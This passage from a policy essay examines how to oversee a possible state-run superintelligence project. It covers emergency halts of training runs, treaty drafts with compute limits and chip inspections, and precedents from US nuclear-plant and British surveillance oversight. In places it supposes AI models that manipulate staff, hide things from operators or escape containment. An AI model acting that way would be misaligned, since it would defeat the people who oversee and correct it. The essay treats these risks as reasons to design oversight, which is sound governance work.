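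Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a quicker way to stop a training run. Any member of the technical staff could halt it through a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Staff would have to justify the halt to internal compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and a serious concern would reach the board a few hours later. The president could also order a halt through the same officer, because the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch. One objection is that a saboteur could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour limits the damage, and that project leaders might not have an hour to spare if a model began to escape.

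Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For urgent warnings, the proposal borrows from CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send the president critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one.

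One proposal would give dissenting staff a process modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements and a surrogate can speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. It would also loosen the legal test for whistleblowers. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a model that has not yet caused harm.

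Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far beyond today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary, even though the project's sponsor would want to win a race. The board would face its hardest test if the president wanted to proceed. Congress would have to decide who appoints the board's members and whether the president could dismiss them. The audit, compliance and risk teams would also belong to the project, so the board would depend on insiders for most of its information.

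### The arguments for one project

Security is the argument that persuades most people. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner thinks this alone justifies a government project.

The security argument for merging companies establishes only that they need help. An intelligence agency could protect three laboratories, though at a higher cost than protecting one. Centralising also does nothing about compromised hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could contain Chinese "trojan horses", and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

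A single project would also end the commercial race within the country. A company that pauses for safety loses customers to one that doesn't, and Anthropic's safety policy has allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival pulls ahead. A government project could set one threshold for pausing, with no domestic competitor to exploit the delay. The race with other countries would continue, though, and the commission's programme would exist to compete in it.

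Finally, one order could stop the whole project. A regulator overseeing several companies has to find the dangerous model, prove its case and deal with appeals, while a project director can end the training run. This works only if whoever holds that power wants to use it, and there would be no rival project to correct a wrong decision. Hastings-Woodhouse's design removes much of that risk by letting many people begin a halt, whereas Aschenbrenner's leaves the decision to the chain of command.

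### The arguments against

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compared a single project with several. They found that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers but might speed up or slow down the race with China. Its effect on security was also unclear, since one project is easier to guard but a more attractive target. Their best guess was that centralising would be harmful on balance because it concentrates power, though they stressed their uncertainty. They preferred measures that would help with either one project or several, and ways to avoid the worst form of each.

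Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and notes that the company's employees could not prevent it because AI would have replaced most of them. His argument unintentionally applies to a government project too, since it would also automate officials and soldiers. He counts on generals to refuse orders, but they would command fewer people who could refuse. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies to the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans dislike that arrangement, and members of Congress have tried to limit it. The comparison fits a president in charge of the only AGI project at least as well.

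Secrecy matters more for the risk of losing control of a model. Outside researchers, customers and rivals can all find faults in a commercial model. Only people with clearance could study a classified one, and they would depend on the project for their access and perhaps their careers. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research might slow it, because a variety of research groups probably makes faster progress. Secrecy does have one clear safety benefit, since a method for building dangerous models is harder to misuse if nobody outside the project knows it.

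In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that China would try to stop an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China would face permanent domination if the project kept control of its superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if the project lost control. Either prospect would give China a reason to attack first. It could begin with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs and escalate to strikes on data centres.

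### Alternatives to a single project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No great power would try to dominate AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Their proposal also includes controls to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists, and investment in domestic chip-making and military AI.

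Deterrence would give a state project an outside check that no domestic law provides, since a foreign power would disregard the project's exemptions. The check would be crude, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the model inside hides things from its operators. A rival might attack a careful project and miss a small, reckless one. Sabotage could also damage the systems that keep a model contained. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI verifiers might one day inspect projects without revealing their secrets, which would address some of these problems.

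RAND's 2026 strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, does not choose between one project and many. It argues that too much is unknown about the path to superintelligence, and that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. Its recommendations include tools for seeing what the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad can do, technology to verify possible agreements, and more regulatory expertise. A government that later centralised AI development would need all three.

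AI Futures' *AI 2040* is the proposal furthest from a classified state-led project. Under its "Plan A", countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, while each side kept the ability to destroy the other's computing power. Publishing the research would let outsiders spot a dangerous method that a classified project might overlook. It would also give the research to any state secretly building its own system, and the plan has a separate supplement on covert projects.

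## Pause and treaty proposals and whether they bind governments

A pause would restrain a state-led project only if it applied to governments as well as companies. Most of the best-known proposals cover governments, either explicitly or in wording broad enough to include them, but few explain how anyone would check whether a military data centre was complying.

### Calls for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, rejected exemptions in 2023. In his *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an end to all large training runs and a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. He wrote, "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." Futurism quoted him as saying that if a country outside the agreement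 built a large computing cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He relied on intelligence reports to reveal such a cluster, so some of the agencies restrained by the ban would also have to police it.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, is less explicit about whether its limits bind governments. It treats them as possible offenders by calling for international institutions that can withstand "rogue development by state and non-state actors". But the first phase depends on laws and regulators that each country sets up for itself, and defence ministries would probably help to draft those laws. The plan's long-term aim is transformative AI under human control, so a ministry could also argue that a supervised military programme was not rogue.

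The one-sentence statement on superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on building it until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. It names no developer and makes no exceptions, and one signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban. In its press release, however, the institute blames technology companies. The two conditions would be especially hard for a secret government project to meet, because scientists could not assess the system and the public would not know about it.

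"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government only to help build the means of slowing AI in case that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes their request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories' main problem is competition, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Governments face the same dilemma with each other, which is presumably why the letter asks for an international effort. The letter leaves open whether the tools would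 apply to the US government's own laboratories.

Some proposals work only if the developers are private. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* (2024) describes a treaty under which developers of general AI would have to show a regulator that the risk of losing control of a model was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, a threshold borrowed from nuclear reactors. Public AI safety institutes would decide how close to loss of control is too close. The essay considers them independent because most laboratories are private. If the government ran the laboratory, the same state would employ both the developers and the people assessing them.

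### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI draft with commentary, offers the most detailed terms. Each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent everyone in its territory from developing it. Governments could hardly be excluded by definition, as they are in the American state laws, because the duties fall on the state. The draft also removes the usual basis for an exclusion by purpose. Anyone who exceeds its limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a defence ministry could not argue that its model was only for logistics.

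| Above this limit | The draft's rule |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations to train a new model | Ban |
| 10^23 operations to train an existing model further | Ban |
| 10^22 operations for any training | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and possible monitoring |
| 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place or network | Chips must stay in a declared facility under monitoring |

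The highest limit matches the one proposed for MAGIC. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, and governments and companies could keep running them. The limits on training and on chips are consistent with each other, since 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

Countries would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. At each facility they could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the operator had told the truth. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

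Article VII allows less intrusive checks where national security is at stake. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries may resent the different treatment. They insist that someone must still verify what these sites do.

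If an American intelligence agency wanted to train a model on intercepted messages using 10^23 operations, the draft would require it to report the run in advance, give the treaty's staff supervised access to the training code and data, and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would also have to approve the run in writing. The EU AI Act would exempt a European agency in the same situation. Article VII of the draft makes a concession on chip monitoring, but Article IV makes none on the approval rule. The draft would therefore put a Chinese official inside an American intelligence data centre, which neither government is likely to accept. Negotiators would probably weaken the approval rule for such sites, which would add a security exemption to the treaty.

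A national-security exemption could also be added later. The treaty's technical body can authorise training runs above 10^24 operations for activities its director considers safe, such as medical technology, and only the United States or China can veto this. If both wanted an exemption for their armed forces, no other country could stop it.

The draft also bars governments from prohibited research, including research into better training methods and faster chips. Each country would create an agency to penalise researchers who broke the rule, but such an agency is unlikely to punish its own government's defence ministry. As an outside check, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations. The researcher's home government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence would also discourage a weapons scientist from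 revealing anything her employer wanted to hide.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. For a major power, this would include the computers its armed forces rely on, and it would be most likely to leave when it felt threatened.

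Enforcement begins with sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. The United States and China form the treaty's initial executive council and decide by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had broken the rules. The other could still act alone if it had credible evidence. Against the two strongest militaries, the treaty's last resort is therefore much the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use for deterrence.

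### Checking a classified site

A country that discovers a prohibited training run must report it and stop it. If the run takes place in the country's own classified facility, the people who know about it are the ones breaking the treaty, so everyone else depends on evidence from outside.

Chip sales offer the best evidence. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier. But the sales records are incomplete, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, 1,000 of these could complete a prohibited training run in 12 days.

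Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips from its size, heat and power lines, but they are much less reliable at finding one with 1,000. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s use 0.7 megawatts before cooling, a load that a military base could easily absorb. Whistleblowers may be the best way to detect a site this small. The draft would void secrecy agreements that stop people from reporting violations and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A government would probably still treat a whistleblower as a spy, even if it had signed the treaty.

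The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home while jointly ordering one in France or India. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it.

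MIRI's other version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is closer to that model. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and would set up a council of 15 countries to approve inspections by majority vote. No single country could block an inspection, though the inspected country would still have to accept the inspectors. This version would bind the major powers more firmly, but it would be harder to get them to sign it.

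One advantage of a limit on computing is that inspectors at secret sites need to learn only whether a large training run took place, not what the model is for. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet and American inspectors weighed and sometimes x-rayed vehicles leaving each other's former missile plants without entering the plants. Inspectors could similarly measure power, heat and network traffic at the edge of a data centre. Scher and colleagues think such measurements would give clues but not be enough without cameras, devices on the chips or people inside.

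### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrows from both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chemical treaty bans the weapons for every member, including its armed forces, but the nuclear treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep theirs because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five must pursue disarmament talks in good faith, but they need not open their military sites.

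The treaty also has a gap for submarines. Under the standard inspection agreement, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, which in practice means naval reactors. The country must promise not to use the material in weapons and tell the agency how much it has withdrawn. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified details about it, and inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. No country had used the procedure when Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines, began negotiating its own arrangement.

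A similar procedure for AI would let a defence ministry take chips out of a monitored data centre if it declared the number and promised not to train large models. This would be a weaker safeguard than the nuclear one. Submarine fuel is hard to turn into a bomb because it has to be removed from the reactor and processed, and the missing material would eventually show up in the accounts. Chips can switch from running a model to training one without being moved, so a count would find none missing, and the only product would be a file that staff can copy.

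The nuclear treaty's record also depends on what counts as success. The treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence anywhere as comparable to a thermonuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty that limited superintelligence to five governments would fail at its main task.

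### Whether governments would sign

The most practical objection to binding governments is that no major power will sign a treaty that restricts its military, and that insisting on one would lose a civilian pause that might be achievable. Companies currently train nearly all the most advanced models, so stopping them would halt most frontier training at once. A defence ministry would need years to assemble the staff and expertise to replace them, and safety researchers could use that time. Scher and colleagues themselves thought in 2025 that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist.

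Governments have accepted limits on their own militaries when a rival accepted the same limits and both could verify them. Under the START treaty of 1991, for example, the American and Soviet governments accepted hundreds of on-site inspections. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, though the agreement included no way to check compliance. The harder problem for AI is that nobody has yet shown that verification would work at a secret site.

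The 1963 test ban shows the limits of a treaty that leaves out activity that is hard to verify. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because outsiders had trouble detecting those. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

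A civilian-only pause could end the same way, and faster. It would leave companies with idle chips and unemployed researchers, and the government would be the obvious buyer and employer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government laboratory with a copy of the best company model would have less catching up to do. The pause would significantly delay AI development only if governments started far behind or agreed not to take over the companies' chips, staff and models.

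### Designs that could survive an exemption

Any proposal meant to prevent even one dangerous system from being built would fail if it exempted security agencies. Such proposals include Yudkowsky's shutdown, the October 2025 prohibition and the core promise of the MIRI draft. An exempt government could build the system legally, and its rivals would have good reason to leave the agreement once they suspected it was doing so.

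A research ban that exempted classified laboratories would fail more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If classified laboratories kept up that pace for a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, the point at which monitoring starts, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations today. Anyone who obtained the methods could then train such a model on 16 chips in about a week.

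Licensing companies, or pacing them as the July 2026 letter envisages, could reduce accidents at companies and ease the commercial race even if the Pentagon were exempt. The same goes for the treaty that relies on public safety institutes.

Chip tracking would survive a national-security exemption best, provided that the exemption covered how the military used its chips and not how many it had. A limit on the number of chips is weak by itself, since about 32 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in a year. A better version would let armed forces run existing models on chips connected by cables too slow for large-scale training, which needs much more data to pass between chips. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing what the chips were running. This would allow most of what militaries now do with AI, but it assumes that existing models are not dangerous to run. That assumption is already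 less safe than it was in 2025. The July 2026 letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. An agency could do such research by running a model without training one.

National law can also create an exemption that a treaty lacks. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as an example of the United States making its industry comply with an arms treaty. The same act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests, although the convention gives members no such right. The drafters of a pause treaty could forbid such exceptions, but a legislature could still pass one.

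## How US nuclear weapons plants and British spy agencies came under outside review

Apart from any treaty, the United States and Britain have each passed laws that let people from outside an agency examine some of its most sensitive activities. Both did so only after scandals and lost court cases, and the American arrangement is now in serious trouble.

### Weapons plants without licences

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the American atomic bomb programme from the army in 1947. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a power company needed a licence from the commission to run a reactor, but the commission's own weapons plants did not need one. The act required any "person" to have a licence and defined the term to include government agencies "other than the Commission". Another clause exempted the contractors that ran plants on the commission's behalf. The commission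 set its plants' production targets and also wrote their safety rules and checked compliance.

In 1974 Congress broke up the commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977 and continued to regulate itself. The U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board* still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the country's defence nuclear facilities.

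### Rocky Flats and Hanford

The Rocky Flats plant, northwest of Denver, made the plutonium cores of American warheads. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. After the 1969 fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, found plutonium in soil outside the fence. The Atomic Energy Commission then acknowledged that plutonium had left the site, much of it from leaking drums stored outdoors.

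On 6 June 1989 dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant. Investigators had flown over it at night with an infrared camera because they suspected its operators were secretly burning waste in an incinerator that was supposed to be shut. In 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The plea did not cover the incinerator, and prosecutors charged no individuals. The plant stopped making cores in 1989 and never resumed. The clean-up lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

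Hanford, in Washington state, produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and for much of the Cold War arsenal. About 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste remain there in 177 underground tanks, some of which have leaked. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine to help the Air Force learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind found out in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old records under public pressure.

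Finishing the Hanford clean-up will cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion and take until 2086, according to a Department of Energy estimate reported by the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business (2025). The department had already spent $65 billion, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. *Hanford cleanup costs triple* (Cary) reports that the department's estimate rose from $107.7 billion in 2016 to between $323.2 billion and $677 billion in 2019.

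Outside regulation would not have prevented all of this. Hanford's first reactors ran during World War II, when nobody had a permanent way to dispose of the waste, and the United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel from its licensed reactors. But power companies keep that fuel in pools and sealed casks under a regulator's supervision, while Hanford stored liquid waste in single-walled steel tanks for decades. An outside regulator would have had less reason to put production first.

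### Fining a federal department

The department's self-regulation began to weaken in 1984, when a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that its Y-12 weapons plant had to obey the federal hazardous-waste law. The department had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it. In 1989 the department signed an agreement with the EPA and Washington state that set deadlines for cleaning up Hanford.

States still had trouble punishing the department. Ohio sued over the Fernald plant near Cincinnati, which processed uranium for weapons, and sought fines for past violations of the hazardous-waste law and the Clean Water Act. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the department. It held that Congress had agreed to fines that force an agency to obey a court order, but not to fines that punish it for past violations. As in its 1976 ruling on state air-pollution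 permits, the Court required clear consent from Congress.

Congress gave that consent within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 6 October 1992, lets states and the EPA fine federal facilities for breaking the hazardous-waste law. The department got three years to arrange treatment of "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, before it could be fined for storing it. The department also kept control of purely radioactive material under the Atomic Energy Act. Congress did not amend the Clean Water Act, so Ohio would still lose that part of its case today.

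The hazardous-waste law also has a narrow national-security exemption. The president can exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it, and must report each exemption to Congress. Presidents have used this power since 1995 for the Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste. The Groom Lake exemption removes only the duty to disclose classified information to unauthorised people. The rest of the law still applies, so the site must meet more requirements than the EU AI Act places on military systems.

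### A board that can demand reports but not changes

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the weapons plants. Sosson's Energy Department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), attributes this to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public. Accidents at civilian reactors, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had also weakened public trust. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) suggests that Congress may have made the board independent in recognition that internal overseers might trade safety against production.

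The president nominates the board's five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. About 110 staff oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites and write weekly reports, which the board has normally published.

Under the U.S. Code, the board can subpoena witnesses, station staff at any defence nuclear facility, see classified material and set reporting requirements that bind the secretary. The secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work, and may refuse information only to someone who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

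The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board makes formal recommendations to the secretary of energy, but it cannot order changes, license or close a plant, fine anyone or delay the construction of a new facility. The secretary receives a draft at least 30 days in advance, according to the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations*, and can comment on it. After the board publishes the final version, the secretary must accept or reject it in writing. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the recommendation goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it.

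In January 2024 the board recommended better safety controls for moving radioactive material around the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where planners had not analysed accidents such as a truck going off a steep cliff. Ignoring such a recommendation is embarrassing, but the secretary can reject it. The department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. The board was worried about nearby workers inhaling tritium if an earthquake started a fire. It could not overrule the secretary, so it used its reporting power to demand a yearly account of safety improvements. The department missed the 4 April 2026 deadline without explanation.

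The statute also excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's review, though not the safety of the plants that handle them. The board may see information about the weapons when its work requires it, but the boundary between weapon safety and plant safety can lead to disputes.

### One member and no quorum

In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to its sites and information. Congress responded in December 2019 with a law that lets the board decide what it needs to see and requires both agencies to report refusals to the defence committees twice a year. The two agencies signed a memorandum on access in 2022.

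The same 2019 act stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. Under the earlier statute, reproduced by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2016), members could serve until a successor took office. A president can now empty the board by nominating nobody. The board has lacked its quorum of three since 31 January 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027. After a year without a quorum, the board can essentially offer only nonbinding advice, according to a GAO warning reported by The Spokesman-Review. It can no longer issue the formal recommendations that the secretary has to answer.

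The department has also been cutting off the board's access to information. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials told staff that the secretary could refuse the board access to matters outside its jurisdiction, and that the department would decide which matters those were. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in a letter of 29 April that the law leaves this judgement to the board. It also rejected some department officials' claim that they need not answer its requests while it has no quorum.

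The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress on 10 July that its access problems were the worst in its history, and listed eight explicit refusals in six months. Officials stopped inviting its staff to a regular safety call, removed information from reports on the Nevada National Security Site and withheld the schedule of plutonium experiments there. They also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads.

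A review of electrical testers at Pantex shows why the limits of the board's jurisdiction matter. Staff use the testers on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous. In March, the department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the review. The department could argue that the testers concern the safety of weapons, which the statute excludes. The board replied that the plant's own safety plan relies on them. Both descriptions are accurate, much as a single AI system can serve both police work and national security. Because the department holds the documents, it can stop the review during the dispute.

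The department has a reasonable case on some points, since the Nevada site also does work outside the board's remit and officials need some privacy to discuss unsettled plans. But the 2019 amendments were meant to stop the department from deciding alone what falls within that remit, and the secretary did not answer the April letter by its May deadline. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign organisation, says the board's staff consider the latest denials worse than those of 2018.

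The board also stopped posting its inspectors' reports while it worked with the department on checking documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The administration has not tried to abolish the board, and requested $45 million for it in fiscal 2027, $3 million more than Congress provided the year before. But the administration had not announced any nominees to the board when that article appeared. In November, nominations were still missing and the department was trying to weaken safety rules as it increased weapons production, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Late that month, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that the board still could not see everything it wanted at the Nevada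 site.

The hazardous-waste law has held up better than the safety board because states enforce it, and a president's neglect cannot leave their environmental agencies without staff. Washington state, for example, fined the Department of Energy about $1 million for withholding data on the Hanford clean-up.

### Secret warrants in Britain

Until 1985 no statute gave British ministers clear authority to tap telephones. They signed warrants under an administrative practice that courts could barely examine. James Malone, an antique dealer whose telephone the police had tapped, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984) that the law was too unclear to justify the interference with his privacy. Parliament responded with the Interception of Communications Act 1985, which gave warrants a basis in statute, provided for a senior judge to review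 them after ministers had signed them, and created a tribunal for complaints.

Ministers still approved warrants alone in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, leaked documents on mass surveillance by the United States and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. In 2015 David Anderson, the official reviewer of terrorism laws, recommended that judges approve warrants instead. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 adopted a compromise, known as the "double lock", that requires both a minister and a judge to approve them.

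MI5, the domestic security service, needs a warrant from the Home Secretary to read a suspect's messages. The Home Secretary must believe that the warrant is necessary for a permitted purpose, such as national security, and proportionate to what MI5 hopes to achieve. A judicial commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, then reviews that decision, and MI5 cannot start until the commissioner approves it.

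If a commissioner refuses to approve a warrant, he must give written reasons. The Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the system, to reconsider, but cannot overrule his decision. In an urgent case, the Home Secretary can issue a warrant first, and a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner then refuses to approve it, the interception must stop, and he can order MI5 to destroy what it collected.

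The same double lock applies to the bulk warrants that let intelligence agencies collect large volumes of communications. A commissioner approves the collection and the general purposes for which analysts may search the data, but not each search. Analysts need a separate targeted warrant to select and read the content of messages from someone they know to be in Britain.

Commissioners apply the principles that a court uses to review government decisions, rather than asking whether they would have issued the warrant themselves. They refuse very few applications. This could mean that officials prepare applications carefully because they expect scrutiny, or that commissioners defer too readily to ministers on security. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the applications are secret.

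The British posts are also harder to leave vacant than the American ones. The Act requires the prime minister to appoint an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the country's most senior judges. The prime minister can remove the commissioner during the three-year term only if both Houses of Parliament agree, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy. The commissioner has inspectors who examine the agencies' records, and a panel of technical experts who advise on how changing technology affects surveillance.

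### A court for people who may never know

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which replaced the 1985 tribunal in 2000, hears complaints against the intelligence agencies and other public bodies that use covert surveillance. A person who suspects surveillance can complain free of charge without proving that it took place. The tribunal can require the agencies to hand over documents and can examine them in secret. Its members, who are senior judges and lawyers, may appoint a barrister to test the agency's evidence when the complainant is excluded from the hearing.

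To avoid revealing secrets in public, the tribunal often decides the law on assumed facts. The parties argue about whether a practice would be lawful if the agency used it, and the tribunal then checks privately whether the complainant was affected. A complainant who loses normally learns only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour. This could mean that there was no surveillance or that it was lawful. If the complainant wins, the tribunal can award compensation, cancel a warrant and order an agency to destroy records.

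The tribunal first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015, when it held that the rules on GCHQ's access to American intercepts had been unlawful because the public knew too little about them. Later that year it found that GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty International's communications for too long. In 2016 it ruled that the agencies had collected bulk data unlawfully for more than a decade, because the practice had been secret and inadequately supervised. Since the end of 2018, either side has been able to appeal on a point of law.

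### What the British reviewers found

The commissioner publishes an annual report, although the prime minister can remove passages that would harm national security. Many of the errors described in these reports are clerical, such as a wrong digit in a telephone number or a request for the wrong dates. In some cases, police searched the homes of innocent people because someone had matched an internet address to the wrong customer. The commissioner must tell the person affected about an error only if it is serious and disclosure is in the public interest.

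The worst known failure under the Act involved MI5. In early 2019 the service told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had been storing intercepted material on a computer system without proper control over who could copy it or when staff should delete it. Fulford called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". Judges had approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. Fulford sent in inspectors, demanded improvements and described the problem publicly in his 2019 annual report.

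In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held the data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019, and that the Home Office should have made more enquiries. The tribunal declined to cancel the warrants. The outside review produced a public finding and better controls, but inspectors who had regularly visited MI5 learned of the problem only when MI5 told them.

The tribunal also depends on honest evidence. In 2025 MI5 apologised for giving false evidence to the High Court in a case about one of its agents, after the BBC showed the evidence was untrue. The tribunal had received the same false account.

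### Clearance, orders, publicity and fines

| | US nuclear safety board | US state waste regulators | British judicial commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Experts whom the president nominates | State officials | Serving or retired senior judges |
| Access to secrets | Broad in law, but the department now withholds much | Limited to officials with clearance | Broad |
| Power to order | Can demand reports, but not changes | Can order compliance with hazardous-waste law | Can refuse a warrant |
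| Public reporting | Yes, but inspectors' reports are suspended | Yes | Annual, with secret passages removed |
| Fines | None | Yes, for hazardous waste | Rarely, and not for mistakes in carrying out a warrant |

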